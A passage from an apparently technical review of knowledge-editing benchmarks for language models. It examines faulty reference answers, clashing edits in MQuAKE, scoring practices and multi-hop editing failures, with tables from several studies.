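SimpleQA had the most careful checks of the three sets. Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 finished questions to a third annotator, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as different from the reference. On inspection, 15 of these were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third annotator's, which left 28 real problems and an estimated error rate of about 3%. Typical problems were ambiguous questions and reputable sources that contradicted each other. This method would miss any error that all three annotators made, such as trusting the same mistaken website.

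At Google, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the 4,326 questions down to 1,000. It would be easy to read this as meaning that three-quarters of SimpleQA was faulty, but most of the cuts had other purposes:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Source website restricts use by AI developers | 809 |
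| Balance of topics and answer types | 637 |
| Ambiguous, or sources in conflict | 145 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

SimpleQA has 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues suspect this repetition is due to poorly chosen incentives for the question writers. Dates make up 32.8% of all answers, so an editing method that was especially good or bad at dates would score higher or lower, with little relevance to how well it would do on users' questions.

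Haas and colleagues removed 145 questions for ambiguity or conflict, which was 12% of the 1,218 that remained at that stage and four times Wei and colleagues' estimate. Haas and colleagues may simply have been stricter. But whenever they had to choose which questions to keep, they had also favoured those that three leading models all got wrong, and good models will tend to be marked wrong on questions with wrong reference answers.

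### How a faulty reference becomes a wrong edit target

The same thing happens when QAEdit keeps only the questions a model got wrong. For example, one NQ-Open question asks who was first inducted into the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. The reference answer is John Fitch, who entered in 2006, but Thomas Edison entered in 1973. This question is in the development set, so it isn't in QAEdit. If it were, the answer "Thomas Edison" would count as a mistake because it doesn't match the reference, and the editor would replace Edison with Fitch. If the edited model then answered "John Fitch", the test would count that as a success.

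An outdated reference has the same effect. For a question about the record number of home runs in baseball's Home Run Derby, NQ-Open lists Todd Frazier as the answer, while the workers for *AmbigQA* found Joc Pederson in early 2020. Editing the model to match the reference would have undone an update it had already learned. If a question is ambiguous, the edit may replace one acceptable answer with another, which does less harm but doesn't correct an error.

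Simple arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. Let *e* be the share of all questions with a wrong reference and *m* the share that the model fails. If the model never happens to give the wrong reference answer, all the faulty questions end up among the failures, and the share of edits with a wrong target is

*e* / *m*

Llama-2-7b-chat failed 66% of QAEdit's questions. If 3% of the references were wrong, about 4.5% of the edits made to fix those failures would install an error. This share rises as models improve. In April 2023, human judges in Wang and colleagues' study marked GPT-4 correct on 90.2% of TriviaQA questions. It missed about 10%, so the same 3% of wrong references would make up around 30% of its edits. A question set that is accurate enough for scoring models may therefore contain too many wrong references for editing a good one.

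For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), a researcher looked up the answers to 50 TriviaQA questions, 25 on which a model had been marked right and 25 on which it had been marked wrong. Three reference answers were incorrect, all for questions the model had been marked wrong on. That is 12% of those questions, but with only 25 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Another 50 questions, from a subset chosen for a different experiment, had no incorrect reference answers.

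Jiang and colleagues measured the problem of outdated answers more directly, using Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the models that Yang and colleagues edited. On 10.3% of the time-sensitive items from Natural Questions and 14.7% of those from TriviaQA, the model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference answer was outdated. Any such item in QAEdit would call for replacing the model's current answer with an outdated one.

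This doesn't necessarily lower a reliability score, because the test checks for the same target that the edit installed. But it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model answers users correctly. As with CounterFact's false targets, this matters less when comparing two editing methods.

### What people ask chatbots

Search queries and quiz questions may also differ from what people type into an assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming, draws on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Seeking information accounted for 24% of use, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. A chart in *What ChatGPT Users Want* shows 21.3%, perhaps because it averages over the whole period, with writing at 28.1% and practical guidance at 28.3%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion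 Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages fall into a broader category, "asking", which includes requests for advice.

Between a fifth and a quarter of messages resemble benchmark questions in purpose, though not all of those will have a short, fixed answer. ChatGPT users sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, so this share would be around 600 million requests for information daily. The study covers only consumer accounts, so it provides little evidence about business products, where an operator might have more specific facts to correct.

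*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) provides the actual text of 1 million conversations, with over 2.5 million turns, from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The conversations average about two and a half turns, whereas each question in the three benchmark sets stands alone. A user might ask about Grete Stern's photographs and then type "who did she marry?", leaving out the name under which ROME stores its edit. The earlier message still contains the name, so the edit may work anyway, but a test of separate questions cannot show whether it does.

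WildChat's users are an unusual group because they found a free service and accepted its terms. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in activity late in the collection period of the larger version of the dataset. Much of that activity is apparently not conversation, and the paper discards everything from September 2024 onwards. The dataset links conversations to a user only through a scrambled IP address, so the logs are poor evidence of whether someone came back to a question after getting a bad answer.

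Neither source can show which answers needed correcting. A person who asks whom Stern married usually doesn't know, so has no reason to object to a wrong name. According to Harvard's summary of the ChatGPT study, no one on the research team saw the messages, which language models sorted into categories. WildChat's transcripts can be read, but someone still has to find the errors. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, draws a random sample of 100,000 English conversations for annotation. Even a full list of wrong answers would not show which ones an operator would think worth an edit.

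Google built FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from questions that reflect interest shown by many users, keeping only those that are difficult for models, can be answered from Wikipedia, and have stable answers. These requirements are sensible for a recall test, but they exclude facts that change.

### Editing in deployed products

None of these studies documents an operator editing the weights of a deployed assistant, so the benchmarks only simulate "real use". QAEdit uses quiz and search questions in place of users' questions, and uses a model's failures on them in place of the corrections an operator would request.

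Operators can also keep an assistant current without editing its weights. Bing Chat, which Wang and colleagues tested in April 2023, combined a language model with Microsoft's search engine, so it could look up recent facts. Developers also replace their models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 between April and September 2024. An operator who moved to each new version would have had to check every edit and perhaps repeat it. Weight editing would then be most useful for facts that search handles badly, or for models that run without search. The three question sets were not chosen with either case in mind. A direct test of how well benchmark scores predict real question answering would need a record of the corrections an operator made and the questions users asked afterwards.

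## Errors found by auditing the benchmark items

Some benchmark items are faulty even though the source question is sound. Other edits may make the stored answer wrong, or the model may have known the answer before any edit. The most thorough audit, *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), examined MQuAKE, the multi-hop benchmark built largely automatically from Wikidata. It focused on two parts: MQuAKE-CF-3K, a sample of 3,000 cases with false edits that most later papers use, and MQuAKE-T, with 1,868 real changes. A case is one chain of facts with its edits, questions and answers. MQuAKE's first authors confirmed the findings.

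### Edits that change other cases' answers

MQuAKE bases each case's answer on that case's edits alone. But a test on 100 cases applies all their edits together, and many cases share a fact, so one case's edit can make another case's listed answer wrong.

One case makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States. Another tests which continent his country of citizenship is on, and its stored answer is Asia. If the tester applies only the first case's edit, a system that handles the edit properly should answer "North America" to the second, and the benchmark will mark that answer wrong.

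Two edited cases can clash in the same way. One changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented. Another changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare and asks who created the official language of the city where the company Housemarque has its headquarters. That city is Helsinki, so the stored answer is Shakespeare. When both edits are applied, the correct answer is Tolkien.

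The auditors wrote a program that followed each chain and flagged any unedited fact in it that an edit from another case would change:

| Benchmark | Cases edited | Unedited cases affected | Edited cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF-3K | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | 100 | 2,013 | 14 |
| | 1,000 | 1,772 | 265 |
| | 2,000 | 910 | 619 |
| | 3,000 | 0 | 998 |
| MQuAKE-T | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| | 100 | 1,421 | at most 1 |
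| | 500 | 1,327 | at most 1 |
| | 1,868 | 0 | 1 |

Editing a hundred cases can affect two-thirds of the benchmark, presumably because its 37 relations and well-known entities often lead to the same few facts. As more cases are edited, the number of unedited cases affected falls, but only because fewer unedited cases remain. The program flags a case when any link changes, even if the final answer stays the same. For example, if Haasan had become a citizen of Japan, the answer would still be Asia.

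Outright contradictions are rare, involving only three cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K. One names Nintendo as the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang, while the other two name Fiat.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, had already found that 998 of the 3,000 cases are broken when all of them are edited. They removed these cases and called the rest MQuAKE-2002. Their count matches the later audit's, but they checked only this setting and one type of error.

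### Questions with a missing link

GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each MQuAKE question, and sometimes all three leave out part of the chain of facts. One case is supposed to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions ask for Mohler's own religion. An edit that gives Mohler a new employer may therefore change the stored answer, even though none of the versions mention his employer.

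Zhong, Lu and colleagues found 672 such cases in MQuAKE-CF-3K (22%) and 233 in MQuAKE-T (12%). They searched each question for synonyms of the relations in its chain. They acknowledge that no list of synonyms can be complete, so some flagged questions may be fine. They also found four duplicate cases in each set.

### Whether to test unedited cases

In the original protocol, which most later papers follow, a tester who edits 100 cases asks only about those 100, so wrong answers stored for unedited cases don't affect the score. The audit's headline figure of up to 76% corrupted data comes from MQuAKE-T with 100 edits and applies only if the tester also asks about the other 1,768 cases. Under the usual protocol, clashes affect at most 33% of the cases tested.

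The auditors nevertheless think testers should include unedited cases. A deployed model gets far more questions about unedited facts than edited ones, and a method can score well on edited facts by applying edits too readily. Their example is MeLLo, a retrieval method from MQuAKE's builders. MeLLo has the model break a question into simpler ones, then checks each answer against the closest stored edit. One question asks for the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated. The model correctly answered "India" to the first part, but MeLLo then retrieved a false edit placing the origin of Carnatic music in Poland, and the model went on to look for Poland's capital.

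Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested 1,689 questions from the versions of CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE used in *AKEW*. For each question, Singh tried every action open to an editor with an external memory: reciting a stored edit, reasoning from retrieved text, or ignoring the edits and letting the model answer alone. Ignoring the edits was never the only action that worked, so a system cannot score higher on these questions by recognizing that no edit applies. When Singh withheld the relevant edit for half of the questions, a system that always chose the best action would have beaten a fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. CounterFact's original records contain locality prompts, but these 1,689 questions do not include them.

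Some evidence suggests that the harm to unedited questions is small. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only edits from other cases and asked for the original answers. Its accuracy was 55.7% with no editing method, 54.2% with MeLLo and 55.5% with DeepEdit, their own retrieval method. But they ran this test on MQuAKE-CF-3K, where edits from other cases often change the right answer, so it is hard to know how much accuracy should drop in a system that works properly.

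### Scores on the corrected benchmark

Zhong, Lu and colleagues resolved the contradictory edits by hand, replaced the duplicates in MQuAKE-CF-3K, and had Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, rewrite all the questions. Their software hides any stored edit that would interfere with the case being tested, because deleting every clashing case would have removed a third of the sample. This works for retrieval methods, which can use a different set of stored edits for each question, although a deployed system would have one set for all questions. For methods that change weights, they selected 6,334 cases that don't clash.

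The table compares accuracy on the original MQuAKE-CF-3K and on a corrected version. GWalk, the auditors' own retrieval method, stores edits as triples, looks up the subject and relation at each step, and uses the model's own answer if it finds no match.

| Method and model | Cases edited | Corrected version | Original (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo, Vicuna-7B | 1,000 | Remastered | 14.4 | 14.6 |
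| GWalk, Vicuna-7B | 1,000 | Remastered | 36.1 | 57.4 |
| GWalk, Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | Remastered | 39.6 | 71.5 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | all | MQuAKE-2002 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| DeepEdit, GPT-3.5 | all | MQuAKE-2002 | 38.0 | 53.7 |

The faulty cases lower the scores of strong methods most, since a weak method would have failed many of them anyway. DeepEdit's scores correspond to about 1,140 correct answers on the full set of 3,000 cases and 1,075 on the 2,002 that remain after the faulty ones are removed. If it did equally well on those 2,002 cases both times, it was marked correct on only about 65 of the 998 faulty ones.

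Some of the improvement comes from an easier test rather than better labels. Cases with long chains are more likely to clash, so removing the clashing cases shortened the average chain from 3.0 facts to 2.7. With 100 edits on Llama-3.1-8B, fixing only the clashes between edited cases raised GWalk's accuracy on the edited cases by 32 points, from 38% to 70%. By the auditors' count, such clashes affected only 14 cases in 100, so the fix must have changed something else as well.

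Errors of this kind seem to distort methods' scores more than their ranking. On Llama-2-7b-chat with all cases edited, six methods ranked in the same order on the original set and on MQuAKE-2002, except that two tied on MQuAKE-2002.

Most methods still do badly on the corrected set. With all 3,000 cases edited, MeLLo scored between 2.3% and 23.1% on five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while GWalk scored between 51.0% and 71.5%. On the 6,334 cases for weight editing, ROME stayed below 1% on all three models tested, and MEND reached about 7% with every case edited. Some of the retrieval methods scored lowest when small models did not follow the format of the example answers in the prompt, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the methods would work with a better model.

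The auditors also suspect that some methods benefited from peculiarities of the old benchmark. RAE and GLAME consult Wikidata, the database that MQuAKE's facts come from. PokeMQA trains its helper components on the MQuAKE cases left out of the 3,000-case sample, which use the same 37 relations as the sample. Zhong, Lu and colleagues say that nobody has yet confirmed an unfair advantage, but their results for PokeMQA suggest one. On Vicuna-7B with all 6,334 cases edited, it correctly answered 30.8% of the edited cases from its training portion but only 3.3% of those from the test portion. The test portion is harder, but GWalk, which needs no training, dropped only from 62.1% to 44.6%.

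Researchers have adopted the corrections unevenly. MQuAKE's builders released their own revision, MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2, which removes the clashes between edited cases but leaves 633 cases with incomplete questions. *HyperPatch* (2026) uses that version, while *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) uses MQuAKE-2002. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) still tests on the original 3,000 cases. The rules for passing a case also differ. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) requires a correct answer to any one of the three versions of a question, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues asked only the first. An accuracy reported on MQuAKE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version and which rule were used.

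### Questions the model could already answer

An item can also have a good answer and still be a poor test of editing. If the unedited model already gets the question right, the edited model can pass even if the edit did nothing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, measured the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on three common benchmarks before and after editing. FT-L in the table is a version of fine-tuning that adjusts one layer and limits how much its weights can change.

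| Benchmark | Unedited (%) | After FT-L (%) | After ROME (%) | After FT-M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData-recent | 47.40 | 56.30 | 97.37 | 100.00 |
| zsRE | 37.49 | 53.82 | 96.86 | 99.98 |
| WikiBio | 61.35 | 66.70 | 95.91 | 100.00 |

A score of 66.7% for FT-L on WikiBio looks like moderate success, but most of it was there before the edits. If editing broke none of the answers that were already right, the share of failures it corrected is

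(66.70 − 61.35) / (100 − 61.35) = 13.8%

The same calculation gives 89.4% for ROME, not far below its raw score. Questions the model could already answer therefore inflate the scores of weak methods much more than those of strong ones. They cannot explain a score of 100%, which requires passing every item, including those the model failed before editing. The unedited model's scores may also be too high, because the usual scoring gives wrong answers partial credit for matching tokens.

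CounterFact mostly avoids this problem because its target answers are false. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), unedited Llama-3-8B passed only 7.8% of CounterFact's edit prompts.

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, from facts that each model had been shown to get wrong. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata in September 2024, covering 26 topics, and removed those with more than one possible object, such as triples about which countries Canada has diplomatic relations with. They used rules to turn the rest into questions, asked three models, and kept the questions each model got wrong: 12,619 for Llama-2-7B, 13,210 for Llama-3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-7B. They used about 2,000 of these per model as edits. They also had GPT-4o write further questions about each fact, which they inspected by hand.

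FT-M, which had scored close to 100% on the older sets, corrected only around 60% of these errors on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and MEMIT's score dropped similarly. GRACE and ICE (which puts the new fact in the prompt) scored best on the edit questions themselves.

The results on other questions were worse. Huang and colleagues tested each fact with rewordings, yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and reversed questions. GRACE did worse on these than the unedited model, and only ICE did much better. Most methods also did worse than the unedited model on questions that needed two to six linked facts. Huang and colleagues also asked about a different attribute of the same subject, such as OpenAI's chief executive after an edit to its chief scientist. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, every method except FT-M and ICE changed more than 60% of these answers. Models edited with GRACE or ICE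 also tended to abandon the corrected answer when a user repeatedly insisted that it was wrong.

FT-M's drop can't be attributed to the choice of questions alone, because a change of scoring can produce a drop as large by itself. Yang and colleagues scored FT-M on Llama-2-7b-chat in two ways on the same zsRE items, without removing those the model already knew. It got 100% under customary scoring and 56.2% under ordinary question-answering evaluation. GRACE also did well on one benchmark and badly on another. It came top on HalluEditBench's edit questions but scored 1.2% on QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat, although both benchmarks use only questions that the model had failed. The questions differ, but a gap that wide probably has more to do with how the testers prompted the model and judged its answers.

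### Keeping only the questions a model fails

HalluEditBench and QAEdit measure correction directly because they use only questions that the unedited model answers incorrectly. The model starts at zero accuracy, so each correct answer to the same prompt after editing is a gain.

Selecting edits from the questions a model fails concentrates wrong reference answers among them. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which describes a benchmark of medical questions, includes a partial safeguard. The researchers first give the model each question with a textbook explanation and discard the item if the model still doesn't give the reference answer. They then ask the remaining questions without the explanation and keep the ones the model fails as edits. The first step usually removes items whose explanation contradicts the reference answer, but an error that appears in both will remain.

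Another drawback is that each model is tested on a different set of questions, the ones it failed. On QAEdit, ROME corrected 58.5% of the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat failed and 69.1% of those that Llama-3-8b failed. Llama-3-8b may be easier to edit, or the questions it failed may be easier to correct. Comparing two methods on one model avoids this problem, as would comparing models on the questions that all of them failed.

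Whether an answer counts as a failure also depends on how the tester checks it. *SUIT* (2025) makes the opposite selection, keeping only CounterFact items that the model answers correctly, so that every edit has to overwrite something the model knows. The same check did not work on zsRE because it required the answer to come first, and Llama-3 often began with words such as "the" (4,902 times) or "he" (388 times). Only 144 of 19,086 items passed, though passing also required correct answers to the related prompts that test locality. A tester who selected failures with such a strict check would keep many facts that the model already knew.

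The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues found that unedited models scored above zero on other questions about facts they had just got wrong. Some of these were yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, where guessing helps, but the models also scored above zero on simple rewordings. QAEdit's results probably reflect this effect. Under ordinary question-answering evaluation on Llama-2-7b-chat, GRACE scored 1.2% on the edit prompts and 8.7% on their rewordings. GRACE changes the model's output only when a question closely matches a stored one, so the unedited model would probably have given many of the correct answers to the rewordings anyway. Other methods' generalization scores may include a similar share of such answers.

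Testers can measure this share by running the unedited model on every test question, with the same prompts, decoding and grading as the edited one, and reporting the difference in scores.

Such a control would also expose a software error that Singh describes. One setting of EasyEdit, the toolkit that Yang and colleagues and many others use, restores the original weights as soon as an edit is finished. A tester who then asks the model questions is unknowingly scoring the unedited model, so the two sets of results would be identical.

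## Which answers should change when one fact changes

*RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes an MQuAKE case in which one edit makes the American music manager Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and another makes Taloga the capital of India. The question asks for the capital of the country to which Pearlman belonged. The expected answer is Taloga, which is hard to dispute given the two edits.

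Other questions about the same edits are much harder to answer. Taloga is a very small town in Oklahoma, and the edits don't settle whether India's capital is now in the United States or Taloga has moved. They also don't settle where the Indian parliament meets or whether Pearlman gave up his American citizenship. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) includes a similar pair, in which the German aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel is a citizen of the Tang Empire, which fell almost a thousand years before he was born, and the empire's capital is Beaumont.

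When an edit corrects a real error, a tester can look up the answers to most of these questions. For example, correcting a model that names the wrong husband for Grete Stern doesn't change the facts about her actual husband, Horacio Coppola. The tester still has to decide which of those facts the model should get right because of the edit. The wedding date can't be inferred from the fact that Stern married Coppola, so a model that gets the date wrong after the edit hasn't failed to apply it.

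### Twelve open problems

Belief revision is the philosophical question of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that model editing is a case of belief revision and has the same difficulties. Under a classical theory from 1985, an agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power when a new one contradicts them, but philosophers have never agreed on how to choose which beliefs to give up. Of the twelve problems the paper lists, five are about defining the task, three are about building benchmarks, and four are about whether models have editable beliefs.

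The Pearlman case illustrates several of the problems of definition. An edit may be consistent with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and no accepted method picks one. More ordinary edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, nobody could say where they lived instead. Some edits would change so much that their consequences are unknown. If the moon were made of cheese, a benchmark builder would have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese. Hase and colleagues would like to test such edits because they are the hardest for an editing method, but nobody can write the answers.

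The consequences of an edit also depend on the model's other beliefs. Two people with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a surprising answer after an edit may be a sensible inference from unusual background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked for this. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in" paired with "London" also comes with no source or evidence, so a tester can't say whether a model should believe it, or keep believing it when a user objects. Finally, working out consequences takes computing power, and a sensible agent stops at some point, but comparisons of editing methods rarely give each the same computing budget.

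Benchmarks are also hard to build because many consequences are only probable. If an edit teaches a model that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, the probability that the animal is venomous should change, but experts could disagree about how much, and averaging their answers would hide a split into two groups. Some items are too vague to have any consequences. zsRE includes the claim that Los Angeles is known for its food, labelled false, and CounterFact gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", although a Google search lists 13 professions.

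Almost all evaluations of model editing change true answers into false ones, but Hase and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it is easier to add a falsehood to a model than to correct a mistake. If that holds in general, CounterFact scores overstate how well an editor would fix real errors. Hase and colleagues suggest testing with events that happened after the model was trained, but warn that such updates may not resemble corrections of older facts that the model gets wrong.

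The other four problems concern the model itself. A model trained on text by many authors may imitate different authors in different contexts, so an edit might change what it writes as one author but not as another. Or the model may be more like a database, in which case its developers are responsible for keeping the contents consistent. Learning to predict the next word of a fixed body of text also gives a model no practice in revising beliefs, so it isn't obvious that a few more steps of similar training would make it revise one. Finally, a model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80% or by writing "I am 80% sure", and editing one may not change the other.

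Hase and colleagues leave open how far these worries apply to models that developers have trained to give truthful and consistent answers. A wrong answer to a follow-up question has at least three possible causes: the editing method worked poorly, the model can't keep its answers consistent, or the model was only imitating its training text.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

To get exact answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and defined five dependencies between relations, such as the effect of a person's place of education on their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple, somewhat noisy sentences from these, and trained a small language model of 83 million parameters on them from scratch. They then fitted a Bayesian model, which calculates probabilities from counts, to the same sentences. If n(o) is the number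 of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r, then

p(o | s, r) = (1 + n(o)) / Σ (1 + n(o′))

where the sum runs over all possible objects o′. For a dependent fact, the Bayesian model averages over the possible values of the fact it depends on:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

An edit counts as extra sentences naming the new school, either 1,000 of them or just enough to make that school at least 95% probable. Suppose 70% of people from the new school are politicians, compared with 10% from the old one. An edit that makes the new school 95% probable then raises the probability that this person is a politician from 10% to 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 10% = 67%.

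In one test case, the edit changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied. The Bayesian model's most likely occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited language model did not make that change. The table covers all the cases where the dependent answer should have changed. The team edited the language model with LoRA and counted an answer as correct if it matched the Bayesian model's most probable answer.

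| Question | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| The same relation for another subject | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98 | 98 |

The correct answer to the dependent question differs between the two columns, so the score of a model that kept its old answers would drop to about zero. This editor looks excellent by the usual measures because it installs the new fact without changing the model's answers about other subjects.

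The 1% is weaker evidence about editing than it seems. The training sentences state each person's occupation directly, so the language model could have memorized it without linking it to a school, but the Bayesian formula infers the occupation only through the school. A reasoner who had often read that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Even in an artificial world, then, the right answer depends partly on which Bayesian model the builders chose. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible and that a larger language model might do better.

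### Six kinds of consequence

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that an edit requires its ripple effects, and consider only facts within two steps of the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test, shown here for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

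| Type | Expected result in the Prince case |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I: a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II: a fact that leads to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
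| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The last row is debatable. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand to determine which of their 54 relations depend on one another. One rule they describe gives siblings the same mother, so applying it here would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. But the edit doesn't specify whether the two are full brothers or half-brothers, and half-brothers may have different mothers.

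A manual check of 200 test questions confirmed that each asked about a property its subject could have, so none asked for the capital of a person. The check did not cover whether each expected answer followed from its edit. Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

The paper by Cohen and colleagues describes 4,000 edits. Half are facts recently added to Wikidata, and the other half are false, 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. The researchers scored only edits that had worked, and only test questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so failed edits can't explain the results. An answer passed if the expected name appeared anywhere in up to 20 generated tokens.

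Average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38% to 66%. Edited models answered at least 86.8% of alias questions correctly in every setting. Yao and colleagues had found only 37.4% for ROME on GPT-J, so the choice of aliases and the scoring must matter a lot. Accuracy on logical generalization varied far more. For ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% with random subjects and 5.5% with popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more facts connected to it.

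Researchers disagree about which type is hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the most challenging, while Zhao and colleagues name the two kinds of compositionality. On GPT-2, the hardest type depends on the editor. ROME's lowest score was on logical generalization (26.5%), but MEND scored higher on logical generalization (39.1%) than on compositionality (17.0% and 13.6%).

A prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, and 29 points higher on LLaMA-7B. GPT-3 averaged 82.8% with this prompt on recent real facts, 90.3% on false facts about random subjects and 77.7% on false facts about popular ones. So GPT-3 did not consistently reason better from real facts than from false ones, although the three sets contain different mixes of questions.

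Many failures were refusals to answer. Among 200 failures of the prompt on LLaMA, 71% were responses such as "unknown" or "a mystery", compared with 45% for ROME. GPT-3 abstained on 49 of 100 logical-generalization questions and LLaMA on 28, which may explain why GPT-3, though much larger, scored lower on them. When a false edit does not settle the answer to a question, "unknown" may be the best response, but the scoring counts it as an error.

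### Multi-hop accuracy before and after editing

In the original MQuAKE experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-J correctly answered 43.4% of the multi-hop questions before editing and 7.6% after editing with ROME.

The first figure counts the old answers as correct and the second counts the new ones, so the drop of more than four-fifths is not a direct measure of lost ability. The final answer changes in every MQuAKE case, so a model on which the edits had no effect would also fall from 43.4% to about zero. In both tests, a question counts as correct if the model answers any one of its three versions correctly.

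GPT-J's accuracy before editing is a rough guide to how often it can link facts it already knows. After editing, its accuracy was about a sixth of that. Missing facts explain little of the gap, since the edited model could still recall every fact in the chain in 86.7% of cases. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 18.1%, although the same prompt made almost no difference to the unedited model, which scored 42.1% with it.

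GPT-J does much better when it can read the new facts, and Zhao and colleagues report 67.2% for the "Imagine that" prompt. Their figures are approximate at best, because one of their tables gives MeLLo's accuracy on GPT-J as 41.2% and another gives 20.3%, apparently for the same test. But a gap this large suggests that the problem is in how ROME stores a fact, and not only in the model's reasoning.

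*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why models edited with ROME can fail multi-hop questions. A model processes a question layer by layer, and earlier research found that it resolves the first link of a two-hop question in early layers and the second in later ones. ROME writes a fact into one layer. Suppose an edit changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, and a user asks which country has the world's tallest building. By the time the model identifies the building as the Burj Khalifa, it may already have passed the layer that holds the new location.

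He and colleagues tested this by placing edits in different layers of GPT-J. They used 240 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact is the first link and 359 in which it is the second. Locality in the table is the share of CounterFact questions about similar subjects on which the model still preferred the true answer.

| Layers edited | Correct, edited fact first (%) | Correct, edited fact second (%) | Locality (%) |
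|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Edits in later layers work better for second links, as the explanation predicts, but they generalize poorly. When the edited fact was the first link, the model answered 92.5% of reworded direct questions correctly when the edit was in layer 5, but only 31.7% when it was in layer 20. Writing the fact into six layers raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the edits lost most of their locality, and the entire gain came from questions where the edited fact was the second link.

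Edited models also tended to stop at the first link, naming the new building when the question asked for its country. When He and colleagues removed the first link's answer from the output of the model edited at layer 5, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121. The same step raised the unedited model's count only from 121 to 125. In 46% of cases, the old answer was still among the ten most probable tokens after the edit.

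The expected answers in these two-hop cases are clear, so the failures are real. However, the experiment tested one editor on one older model, and its prompt discouraged the model from writing out intermediate steps.

Systems that do write out the steps fail differently, because one early mistake carries through the rest of the chain, as Guo, Sun and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*. Accuracy also depends heavily on the underlying model. In *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) wrote 11,924 questions that involve relations with several objects or require combining several conditions. MeLLo answered 39.47% of them with GPT-4o-mini and 3.83% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

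### Consequences derived from rules

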